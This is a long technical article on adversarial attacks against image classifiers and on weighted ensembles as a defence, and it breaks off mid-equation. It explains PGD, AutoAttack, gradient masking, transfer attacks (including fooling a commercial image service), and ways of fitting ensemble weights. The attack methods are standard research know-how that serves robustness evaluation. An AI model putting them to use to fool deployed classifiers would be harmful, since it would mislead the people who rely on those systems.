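# Weighted ensembles of image classifiers as a defence against adversarial attacks

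## Adversarial examples and how defences are tested

A weighted ensemble of image classifiers combines the outputs of several neural networks that label the same picture, giving some more weight than others. Researchers have proposed such ensembles as a defence against adversarial attacks, which alter a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet cause a classifier to mislabel it. If an ensemble resists attacks better than a single network, the gain may come from averaging several models, from how the members were trained, or from the choice of weights. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how attacks work and how researchers measure resistance to them.

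### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel. That makes 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The network passes them through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one score per class, the logit. Writing $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$, the softmax function turns the ten logits into probabilities that sum to one:

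$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means the prediction is correct. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, normally the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the correct class $y$. This loss is close to zero when $p_y$ is close to one, and it grows as $p_y$ shrinks.

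### Small changes, wrong labels

An adversarial example is a misclassified image that lies within a stated distance of a correctly classified one. This distance, called the perturbation budget and usually written ε, must be given with a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary straight-line distance.

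A typical L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets an attack change all 3,072 colour values in an image, each by at most 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. A change that uses the full budget has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5 that is common on the same dataset. Robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack, is therefore only comparable between studies that use the same norm and budget.

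Ordinary networks fail under attacks well within these limits. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) attacked a conventionally trained ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network that correctly labelled 94.36% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. Its accuracy fell to 49.09% at a budget of 1/255, 4.86% at 2/255 and zero at 4/255.

### Projected gradient descent

Random noise of this size would do little harm. An adversarial change is harmful because the attacker searches for it. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the reference attack. Like training, PGD uses gradients of the loss, but it keeps the model's parameters fixed and changes the image to increase the loss.

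The attacker starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget. They then compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each of the 3,072 colour values, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. Every value moves one small step α in that direction. A projection follows: any value that has strayed further than ε from the original goes back to the limit, and any value outside the range of a valid image goes back inside it. The attacker repeats the cycle, often for tens or hundreds of rounds. In symbols, with $x^t$ for the image after $t$ rounds and $\Pi$ for the projection,

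$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a value that starts at its original level and always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after four steps. The repeated attack improves on its predecessor, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), by reversing a value's direction when the sign of its gradient changes. FGSM takes only a single step of size ε.

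Because the loss surface has many peaks, attackers often restart PGD from several random points and keep any adversarial example they find. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around individual test images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly. They conjectured from these experiments that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Robust accuracy measured with any attack is still only an upper bound, because a better search could lower it.

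### What AutoAttack adds

The tester must choose PGD's settings, and a bad choice makes the defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two common causes of failure. When a network gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly one, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the image. Multiplying every logit by a large constant can cause this without changing any predicted label.

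AutoAttack is an ensemble of four attacks, not of classifiers. It runs them with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two of the four are versions of an improved PGD that starts with steps of twice the budget, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far. One version keeps the cross-entropy loss. The other targets nine wrong classes in turn, and its loss is a ratio of differences between logits, so rescaling the logits has no effect. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted label. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and checks the classifier's scores after each one.

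Croce and Hein ran the package on 49 published deterministic models. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. One defence with 93.52% clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images it labelled correctly, scored 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack but 0.00% under the targeted one, so testing with only the first attack would have made it look robust.

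The fixed settings also made results from different laboratories comparable, and AutoAttack became the measure used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. It was still the leaderboard's standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). AutoAttack can lower accuracy much further than plain PGD, even for networks with some resistance. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one CIFAR-10 model had 51.31% accuracy under 50 rounds of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, both at 8/255. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduced accuracy to below 10% for nearly every model without a robustness defence, which made the test too harsh to rank them.

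### What the attacker knows

An attacker who follows a gradient needs a network to compute it on. The least informed attacker has only surrogates, which are other classifiers trained for a similar task, and hopes that images that fool them will also fool the target. These transfer attacks often work because separately trained networks share many weaknesses, but they are weaker than direct attacks. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% accuracy against transferred examples and 46% against an attacker with full access.

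An attacker may know only part of an ensemble. The attacker may have a copy of one member, perhaps because the ensemble's makers downloaded it from a public collection, and may attack that member alone. With copies of all the members, the attacker can search for a single perturbation that fools as many of them as possible. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish this joint attack on a pool of models from the transfer of an attack computed on one. An attacker who has every member but not the ensemble weights would have to guess the weights, for instance by assuming that all members count equally. The attacker needs both the members and the weights to compute the gradient of the ensemble's real output. In a white-box attack on an ensemble, the attacker has all of this knowledge.

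Assuming that attackers cannot see the models can be reasonable for a system that hides them, but it is a poor basis for claiming that the classifier itself is robust, since one leak removes the protection. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, treat security against white-box attackers as the stronger ideal, and security against attackers who see only the model's predictions as the more tractable goal for deployed systems.

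### Masked gradients and adaptive attacks

An attacker who knows everything about a defence can still fail by using that knowledge badly. A defence can make gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples around the original image. This is called gradient masking. PGD relies on gradients, so its steps then lead in unhelpful directions or leave the image unchanged, and the defence looks stronger than it is.

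Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced the problem to three designs and found a way to attack each. Some defences contain a step without a usable derivative. The attacker runs the network forwards as usual but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence draws random numbers at test time, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. If a long chain of computations makes the gradient vanish or explode, a change of variables can remove the chain from the calculation. The first case matters for ensembles that count votes, because the tally stays constant under tiny changes to the image and then jumps. PGD therefore needs a smooth substitute, such as the members' averaged probabilities.

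Athalye and colleagues tested their attacks on nine defences presented at a leading 2018 conference as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training.

This record is why defences should face an adaptive attack, one that the tester designs against the particular defence. The defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does. Running AutoAttack is not enough to show this, because it uses the same settings for every model, and Croce and Hein themselves offered it as a minimal test. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluating defences. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it, testers should run adaptive attacks, use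 several kinds of attack, and check that each has converged; AutoAttack helps with the last two.

Masking also leaves signs in published results. It is suspicious if one-step attacks beat repeated ones, if random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, if an unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy to zero, or if attacks without access to the network's internals beat attacks with it. Tramèr and colleagues found the last of these signs in a well-known classifier for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The classifier had been trained on one-step adversarial examples. A one-step attack computed on the network itself produced an error rate of 26.6%, while the same kind of attack, computed on an undefended network and transferred, produced 36.3%. Training had made the network's own gradients less useful for attacking it.

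### Adversarial training, the single-model baseline

Done properly, adversarial training is the defence that has lasted best. During training, an attack such as PGD alters each picture before the network learns from it, and the label stays the same. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

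The inner part finds the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the parameters θ to lower the average loss on the perturbed training images. If the inner search is weak, as with one-step attacks, training can lower this average by changing the network so that the search fails, which is how the masking described above arose.

Amini and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 against PGD at 8/255. It classified 84.59% of unaltered images correctly, almost ten points fewer than the undefended ResNet-18. Under attack at a budget of 4/255, it still classified 68.88% correctly, while the undefended network classified none correctly. Its accuracy fell to 49.12% at 8/255 and to 11.97% at 16/255, twice the budget used in training.

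Larger networks and better training have raised the highest robust accuracy well above the 46% of 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) examined the 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench listed at 8/255, the newest of them from 2024. The most robust model reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images. The average under AutoAttack was 53.44%. Bunzel's main concern was the loss of clean accuracy, which averaged 7.59 points relative to ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture.

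The leaderboard record of 75.28% robust accuracy belongs to Amini and colleagues, who took an existing adversarially trained network with 73.71% robust accuracy and added an operation that flattens small variations in its internal signals. They acknowledge that this masks gradients. They checked the gain with Square Attack, which needs no gradients, and an adaptive attack designed to avoid the flattened regions. Most of the improvement remained, but they ran both checks on a ResNet-18, a far smaller network than the record holder. This makes 73.71% the safer figure for adversarial training alone. An ensemble that claims to advance the state of the art at this budget should be compared with both figures, and one that claims a benefit from combining models should also beat its own best member.

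### Why several models might help

The reasoning behind an ensemble defence resembles an old argument about computer networks, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues recall. If every machine runs identical software, one exploit can bring down all of them, so variety limits the damage. Applied to classifiers, the argument assumes that members make different errors, that a perturbation that fools one member will therefore leave most of the others unaffected, and that the vote will be right if most members still give the right label.

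Two networks that have trouble with different ordinary photographs can still share a weakness that an attacker can find, because the attacker searches for the worst perturbation instead of drawing one at random. If each member votes for one class, the ensemble is right whenever the members that are still right hold more than half of the total weight. That guarantee is lost if the ensemble averages scores, because one member that is wrong by a huge margin can outweigh several that are narrowly right.

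## How a weighted vote works and how its weights are fitted on held-out images

The rule for combining the members' outputs affects how much one confident member can change an ensemble's prediction. Almost all image ensembles use one of three rules: a hard vote, an average of the members' probabilities, or an average of their logits. Both averages are soft votes.

### Three ways to combine the outputs

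Let $w_m$ be the ensemble weight of member $m$. The weights are never negative and they sum to one. Equal weighting gives each of $M$ members a weight of $1/M$. Write $p_{m,k}$ for the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$, and $z_{m,k}$ for the corresponding logit. In a hard vote, each member puts its whole weight behind its top class:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{hard}} = \arg\max_k \sum_m w_m \, \mathbf{1}\left[k = \arg\max_j p_{m,j}\right]$$

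The bold 1 stands for one when the statement in brackets is true and for zero otherwise. A soft vote keeps the members' confidence and averages either the probabilities or the logits:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{prob}} = \arg\max_k \sum_m w_m \, p_{m,k} \qquad\qquad \hat{y}_{\text{logit}} = \arg\max_k \sum_m w_m \, z_{m,k}$$

Suppose three members must decide between cat and dog, and they give probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 for cat. With equal weights, the average for cat is 0.533, so a soft vote picks cat. A hard vote picks dog, because two of the three members prefer dog, however narrowly. Weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 lower the average for cat to 0.46, so the soft vote also picks dog.

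Logit averaging gives the same labels here. With two classes, only the difference between a member's two logits matters. This difference equals the log-odds of cat, which is 2.20 for the first member, −0.41 for the second and −0.85 for the third. With equal weights, the average is 0.31, which corresponds to a probability of 0.58 for cat. The unequal weights make the average slightly negative, so the label is dog.

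The two soft votes can choose different classes when a member is extremely confident. If the first member's probability for cat rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the weighted average of probabilities moves from 0.46 to 0.48, and dog still wins. But the member's log-odds rise from 2.20 to 6.91, and the weighted average of logits now gives cat a probability of 0.71. When probabilities are averaged, no member can shift a class's average by more than its own weight. Averaging logits has no such limit, so a member with a small weight can still change the ensemble's decision if an attacker drives its logits far enough.

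Applying softmax to averaged logits gives the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. One member with a probability near zero for a class can therefore make the ensemble's probability for that class very low, even if the other members favour it. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) proved in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* that, on every image, an equally weighted ensemble's log-probability for the correct class is at least the average of its members' log-probabilities, whether it averages probabilities or logits. For averaged probabilities, this holds because the logarithm is concave, so the log of a mean is never below the mean of the logs. For averaged logits, the log of the geometric mean equals the mean of the logs, and rescaling can only raise it because the unscaled values sum to at most one.

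The theorem compares the ensemble's confidence in the correct class with that of its average member, so it does not guarantee a correct label. If the animal in the example is a dog, the members give the correct class probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, whose geometric mean is 0.35. Probability averaging gives dog 0.47 and logit averaging gives it 0.42. Both values exceed 0.35, but both methods choose the wrong label.

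### When members use different scales

Soft voting relies on a probability of 0.9 meaning roughly the same thing from every member. This often isn't the case, typically because networks are overconfident. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides a network's logits by a constant $T$, chosen on held-out images, before the softmax. This never changes the network's own label, but *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that it can change the label of an ensemble that averages the corrected probabilities. In the example, a temperature of 2 for the first member turns its 0.9 into 0.75. The equal average for cat falls from 0.533 to 0.483, and the ensemble switches to dog even though each member's top class stays the same. In a logit average, dividing one member's logits by 2 has the same effect as halving its weight, so scale and weight are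 partly interchangeable.

Researchers disagree about whether to average probabilities or logits. Ju, Bibaut and van der Laan (2017), in *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, argued for probabilities because different networks' logits may differ in magnitude. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) found that averaging logits worked better in ensembles that mixed networks for different kinds of input. On CREMA-D, a collection of acted emotional speech with video, logit averaging was the most accurate method at every ensemble size from two to eight. Averaging uncorrected probabilities was the least accurate, and temperature scaling closed part of the gap. The choice hardly mattered for similar networks on CIFAR-10. In Ju and colleagues' experiments, the two averages of four identically designed networks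 differed by at most 0.01 percentage points.

### Why the weights need images of their own

A network's performance on its own training images is a poor guide to how much weight it should get. Suppose one member has memorised the training set and labels 100% of it correctly, but only 70% of new images. A second member labels 85% of the training set and 80% of new images correctly. Weights proportional to training accuracy would be 0.54 for the first member and 0.46 for the second. Minimising cross-entropy on the training images would be worse, because it would give the first member all the weight. That member assigns nearly every correct training label a probability close to one, so shifting weight towards it always lowers the loss. The ensemble would then label 70% of new images correctly, although the second member alone would label 80% correctly.

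The labelled images are divided into three parts: a training split for the ensemble's members, a held-out split for fitting the weights, and a test split used only to measure the result once the weights are fixed. Ju and colleagues used 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for training, 5,000 for the weights and 10,000 for testing. Fitting takes little computation once the networks are trained, because each member processes the held-out images only once and the remaining calculation has one unknown per member. The drawback is that the members cannot learn from the 5,000 held-out images.

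Held-out images must be new to the ensemble's members. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, Asare (2026) found that 36% of the test images in a widely used public collection of brain scans had a near-duplicate in the training folder. Six networks scored between 94.5% and 95.6% on the full test set, but only 90.3% to 91.7% on the 773 test images that shared neither a duplicate nor an identified patient with the training folder. Before fitting any weights, Asare grouped images by patient and by duplicate so that no group could be split between training and weight-fitting.

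### Stacking

Setting aside a separate split is wasteful when labelled images are scarce. *Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) introduced a way to fit the combination rule on predictions for data the models were not trained on. In the common five-fold version, the researcher cuts the training data into five parts, trains each member on four of them and records its predictions on the fifth. After five rounds, each member has a prediction for every image, made by a copy that was not trained on that image. The researcher fits the combination rule to these predictions and usually retrains the members on all the data before use. With three members, this requires training fifteen temporary networks, which is why Ju and colleagues settled for a single held-out split.

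In stacking, the combiner can be a weighted average or any other model that takes the members' outputs as input and predicts the label. An early study, *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, found that stacking worked best when the combiner received the members' confidences and not only their chosen labels. A more flexible combiner also has more parameters to fit. Asare's weighted average of six networks had five free weights, since the sixth follows from the other five. The stacked version, a logistic regression that computed four class scores from 24 log-probabilities, had 100 coefficients, including the constants.

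This freedom makes stacking especially sensitive to a leak from the test set. Asare's stacker reached 95.75% when he fitted it on held-out images. It reached 97.50% when he fitted it on four-fifths of the test set at a time and measured it on the remaining fifth, although no image, near-duplicate or identified patient appeared in both parts of any split. The stacker had learned how the test folder differed from the training folder, which nobody deploying the system could have known. Asare calls such a result optimistically biased. The plain weighted average did not improve when its weights were fitted on the test set in the same way, scoring 95.25%, against 95.50% with weights from the held-out split.

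### Weights computed from accuracy

The simplest rule makes each weight proportional to the member's accuracy on the held-out split. Accuracies of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.75 give weights of 0.343, 0.335 and 0.322, all close to one third. In a hard vote, these weights affect the result only when all three members choose different classes, because any two members together hold more than half the weight. Members usually have similar accuracies, so proportional weights are usually close to equal.

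A rule from decision theory spreads the weights further apart. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, attribute it to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that the best weight for a voter who is right with probability $p$ is the logarithm of the odds of being right:

$$w = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The proof assumes two equally common classes and voters who make their errors independently. A vote for cat from a voter with 90% accuracy is nine times as likely if the animal is a cat as if it is a dog. Because the errors are independent, we can multiply these ratios across voters, and taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum. The class with the larger sum is more probable.

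Members with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 receive log-odds weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85, or 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22 when rescaled to sum to one. The two smaller weights add up to less than the largest, so the ensemble always outputs the first member's prediction and is 90% accurate. With equal weights and independent errors, the majority would be right 86.8% of the time, so the log-odds rule is better on ordinary images. However, it also means an attacker needs to fool only the first member, rather than two members as with equal weights.

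With more classes, agreement between two members is stronger evidence, because independent members seldom pick the same wrong class by accident. If there are ten classes and a member's wrong votes fall evenly on the other nine, the same reasoning gives a weight of $\log\left(9p/(1-p)\right)$. The three weights become 4.39, 3.04 and 3.04, so the two weaker members now outvote the first when they agree. Their agreement is much weaker evidence under attack, because an attacker can push both towards the same class on purpose.

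Real networks' errors are far from independent, even without an attacker. Asare's six networks each mislabelled about 5% of the test images. If their errors were independent, all six would be wrong together on about one image in 64 million, but they were all wrong on 52 of 1,600. The log-odds rule counts each vote as independent evidence, so it gives too much weight to a group of members that share the same mistakes.

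Berend and Kontorovich studied the case where the accuracies are only estimates, in which no rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies. Inserting the estimates into the log-odds formula works well if each member has made a good number of both correct and wrong predictions on the held-out images. A member with no errors on a small held-out split would receive an infinite weight. For very small samples, they analysed the weight $\hat{p} - 1/2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated accuracy. It follows the log-odds closely near 50% accuracy but grows much more slowly near 100%. In the example with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, it gives the first member exactly half the total weight, so the other two together can tie with it but not beat it.

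### Weights that minimise a loss

Accuracy ignores how the members' errors fit together. A mediocre member that succeeds where the others fail may be worth more than another strong member that repeats their mistakes. To take this into account, a researcher can choose all the weights at once, so that the combined prediction has the lowest cross-entropy on $n$ held-out images. With $y_i$ as the correct class of image $i$, and $p_{m,y_i}$ as the probability that member $m$ gives it, the problem is

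$$\min_{w} \; -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left( \sum_m w_m \, p_{m,y_i} \right) \quad \text{with } w_m \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_m w_m = 1$$

Mostafa, Hossain and Khan (2025), in *Deep Learning Approaches with Explainable AI*, used the two-class form of this rule to combine three networks that classify brain scans. They describe fitting the weights as a convex problem. The members' probabilities are already known, so the inner sum is linear in the weights. The negative logarithm of a linear expression is convex, and so is a sum of convex functions. The permitted weights also form a convex set, since a mixture of two valid sets of weights is valid. Convexity guarantees that if no small change to the weights lowers the loss, no large change will either, which is not guaranteed when training the networks themselves.

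As an example, consider an ensemble with two members whose weights are fitted on two held-out images. Member A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the first image and 0.2 on the second, while member B gives it 0.5 and 0.6. If A has weight $w$ and B has weight $1 - w$, the ensemble's probabilities are $0.5 + 0.4w$ and $0.6 - 0.4w$. The average loss is lowest when these are equal, at $w = 0.125$, where it is 0.598, compared with 0.636 for equal weights and 0.602 for B alone. A gets little weight despite its high probability on the first image because the logarithmic loss heavily penalises its low probability on the second.

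Requiring the weights to be non-negative often pushes some of them to zero, which removes those members from the ensemble. Ju and colleagues see this as an advantage because a smaller ensemble varies less and is easier to interpret. However, they found that a loose bound on the total size of the weights worked better than a tight one. In an ensemble meant as a defence, each zero weight also leaves an attacker one fewer network to fool.

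A related rule gives each member a weight proportional to the probability it assigns to all the held-out labels together. In practice, this selects a single member rather than sharing out the weight. If one member's average loss is only 0.01 lower than another's, the gap over 5,000 images adds up to 50, and the ratio of their weights is $e^{50}$, about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Ju and colleagues found that one network received nearly all the weight in every experiment.

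Greedy selection, which Caruana and colleagues proposed in 2004, sets the weights by adding members one at a time to an ensemble that starts empty. Each round tries adding every available member, scores the resulting average prediction on the held-out split, and keeps the addition that scores best. The same member can be selected repeatedly, and its weight is its share of the selections. If ten rounds select one member five times, another three times and a third twice, their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Unlike gradient-based methods, greedy selection can maximise accuracy directly, even though accuracy stays constant as the weights change slightly and then jumps. But it can overfit a small split, because every round picks the best of many noisy scores.

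### Weights that change with the image

All these rules use the same weights for every image. An ensemble can instead compute new weights for each image, for instance by giving more weight to the most confident members. Confidence is often measured by entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is low when the probability is concentrated on a few classes. In the cat and dog example, a rule that strongly favours low entropy would give most of the weight to the first member, which gives cat a probability of 0.9.

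When a member disagrees with the rest of the ensemble, its confidence does not show whether it is right. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tried to reweight language models for each word fragment by either their entropy or their disagreement with the rest of the ensemble. This proved difficult, which the paper attributes to neither measure separating correct but unusual predictions from wrong ones. The problem should be worse for attacked images, because many attacks make a member both wrong and confident. A rule that rewards confidence would then give more weight to the member that has been fooled.

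### How precisely a held-out split can fix the weights

Every fitted weight inherits the randomness of the images used to fit it. When a member's true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its measured accuracy on $n$ randomly drawn images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 80% accuracy and 2,000 images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 0.9 percentage points. A member that is truly 80% accurate will score between about 78.2% and 81.8% on 95% of such splits. Quadrupling the split to 8,000 images would only halve the standard error.

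Two members measured at 80% and 78% may thus be equally good. Since both are tested on the same images, the precision of the comparison depends on how often one is right and the other wrong. If their errors were independent, this would happen on about 660 of the 2,000 images, and the standard error of the difference would be 1.3 points, so a two-point gap would be weak evidence that one is better. If they share most of their mistakes and only one of them is right on just 200 images, the standard error drops to 0.7 points and the same gap is fairly convincing.

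The uncertainty affects some weighting rules more than others. Proportional weights barely change. An extra 0.9 points of accuracy for the member at 80% raises its weight from 0.343 to about 0.346. But the first two weights, 0.343 and 0.335, differ by only a few times that increase, so a new split could reverse their order. Log-odds weights are less stable for very accurate members. A member with 99% accuracy makes only about 20 errors on 2,000 images, and the standard error of its log-odds is 0.22, four times as large as at 80%.

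Choosing weights to minimise a loss can give members very different weights based on little evidence. Asare fitted the weights of his six networks on 1,093 held-out scans. MedSigLIP-448, a network pretrained on medical images and text, received 0.713, and EfficientNetV2-M, an ordinary image classifier, received 0.015, although their accuracies on those scans correspond to seven and ten errors. On the test set, EfficientNetV2-M was the most accurate of the six. The small number of held-out scans is only part of the explanation. They came from the same folder as the training scans, and all six networks scored above 98% on them, so they were also unrepresentative.

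Researchers can check how stable the weights are by fitting them several times on different parts of the data. *Super Learner* (2026), a tutorial on stacking outside image classification, did this for a regression model and a random forest. The regression model's weight ranged from 0.694 to 0.819 over five fits, which the tutorial describes as a relatively small variation. The two models ranked in the same order every time, but the second decimal place of such weights is not meaningful.

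Reusing a held-out split makes it less reliable for later choices. If the same images are used to decide when to stop training, set the temperatures, fit the weights and choose how many members to keep, they no longer provide an independent check on the last choice. *OxEnsemble* (2025), which combines classifiers of skin images, found that validation scores were too noisy to choose the size of the ensemble. The paper describes this as unsurprising because the method had already used all the data outside the test set to fit its weights.

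### Fitted weights against equal weights

On unaltered images, most of an ensemble's advantage comes from averaging. Ju and colleagues trained four 110-layer ResNets that differed only in the randomness of their training. The best one classified 93.99% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Averaging the four networks' probabilities with equal weights raised this to 95.41%, and fitting the weights added 0.01 percentage points. Fitting the weights mattered more for some other groups of networks they tested.

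| Members | Hard vote, equal weights | Equal average | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ResNets with 8 layers | 90.00 | 90.68 | 90.73 |
| Four ResNets with 110 layers | 95.10 | 95.41 | 95.42 |
| One VGG and three ResNets | 94.33 | 94.55 | 94.75 |
| The same four and five weak GoogLeNets | 87.20 | 90.07 | 94.77 |
| All networks in the study | 94.10 | 94.48 | 95.02 |

The fourth row shows the largest gain. The researchers deliberately undertrained five GoogLeNets, which reached only about 83% each and outnumbered the four good networks. With equal weights, the undertrained networks lowered the average by more than four points, while the fitted weights gave them almost no influence. Small differences elsewhere in the table are less reliable, because Ju and colleagues report what appears to be the same VGG and ResNet combination twice, with identical equal-weight averages but with 94.69%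 and 94.75% for the fitted weights.

In another of their experiments, adding a single Network-in-Network model, an older and weaker design, cut the accuracy of the equal average from 94.55% to 89.74%, while the fitted ensemble stayed near 94.75%. Ju and colleagues attribute the drop to the new model's overconfidence, but they may have applied softmax twice to some of the other networks. On five sample images, the VGG and a 32-layer ResNet never gave the correct class more than 0.2319, although both are accurate networks. Softmax produces almost exactly this value, $e/(e+9) = 0.232$, when its input is already a probability vector with a single one and nine zeros. In an equal average, a member on the normal scale would outweigh these squeezed outputs. The fitted weights would then have corrected a mismatch of scale that correct probabilities might have avoided.

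Later comparisons on medical and plant images mostly find little gain from weighting. Asare's equal average and hard vote both scored 95.44%, and the weighted average scored 95.50%, a difference of one scan in 1,600. The stacker fitted on held-out scans classified a few more correctly, but no ensemble was significantly better than EfficientNetV2-M alone, which scored 95.56%. The six networks agreed too often for any weighting to help much. Even choosing a correct network for every scan that at least one network classified correctly would have scored only 96.75%.

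*AgriMind* (2026) reports 99.23% accuracy in recognising plant diseases, both with equal weights and with weights proportional to validation accuracy. The tie was almost inevitable, because the three networks had validation accuracies of 95.5%, 95.3% and 96.3%, which gave nearly equal weights of between 0.332 and 0.336. Giving one network two-thirds of the weight lowered accuracy to 98.77% or 98.42%, depending on the network.

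Weighted voting gave mixed results in *Optimized Weighted Voting System for Brain Tumor Classification Using MRI Images* (2026). On one collection of scans, a vote weighted by the performance of seven classifiers scored 98.36%, compared with 99.13% for equal votes. On another, giving the strongest classifier extra weight raised accuracy from 99.54% to 99.69%. Mostafa and colleagues report a larger gain in telling Alzheimer's disease from milder impairment, from 97.65% for a majority vote to 99.21% for their system. However, their system combines fitted averaging with stacking, so the improvement cannot be credited to the weights.

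The evidence favours equal weights as the default when the members are similar in quality and scale, with fitted weights to guard against a bad member. All of this evidence comes from unaltered images, and the member that deserves the most weight on those images may be the easiest to attack. For example, log-odds weights fitted on clean images would give 0.62 to the undefended ResNet-18 of Amini and colleagues and 0.38 to their adversarially trained one. The undefended network would then decide every label in a hard vote between the two, although its accuracy falls to zero under attacks with a budget of 4/255. Some defences therefore fit their weights on attacked images, while SWEEN and CEAR, which aim for a proved radius of safety, use held-out images with added random noise.

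## Attacks transferred from other models

An ensemble can outvote a fooled member only if enough of the remaining weight stays with the correct class. That depends on how often an image that fools one network also fools others.

### Measuring transfer

The transfer rate from network A to network B is the share of A's adversarial examples that also fool B. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) define it as

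$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{\text{number of examples that fool both A and B}}{\text{number of examples that fool A}}$$

They count only images that both networks label correctly before the attack. Otherwise B's ordinary mistakes would count as successes for the attacker.

Ravikumar and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in the random seed. They ran 40 rounds of PGD at 8/255 on one ResNet-18, which produced 9,085 adversarial examples on average, and about 90% of these fooled a ResNet-18 trained from another seed. The rate rose to 98% when they trained both networks with the Adam optimizer instead of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For VGG11, an older and simpler design, the rate was 59% with SGD and 52% with Adam.

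The transfer rate also depends on the attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest L2 change that alters the label, and fewer than 4% of its examples transferred between the ResNet-18s trained with gradient descent. When the attack also required the wrong class to outscore the others by a wide margin, 83% of its examples transferred, but the average L2 change grew from 0.18 to 0.99. An image just beyond one model's decision boundary may still be on the correct side of another's. A low transfer rate is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the attacker was trying to make the examples transfer.

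### Why one image fools different networks

Networks that learn the same classes from the same photographs tend to learn many of the same features, such as the texture of fur. A perturbation that disturbs one of these features can affect every network that relies on it. Changing the training data only partly removes the problem. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) trained one network on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and 14 others on copies altered by different reversible transformations. On average, 49.53% of the FGSM examples made on the first network fooled the others.

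The attacker doesn't need the target's training data either. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) altered 100 photographs using a VGG-16 network and sent them to Clarifai, a commercial service whose networks and training data they did not know. They judged, subjectively, that Clarifai gave 57% of the altered photographs labels unrelated to the picture.

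Gradients give a more precise account. If $g_B$ is the gradient of B's loss with respect to the image, a small perturbation δ raises that loss by about $g_B \cdot \delta$. When δ has length $r$ and follows A's gradient, this becomes

$$r \, \|g_B\| \cos\theta$$

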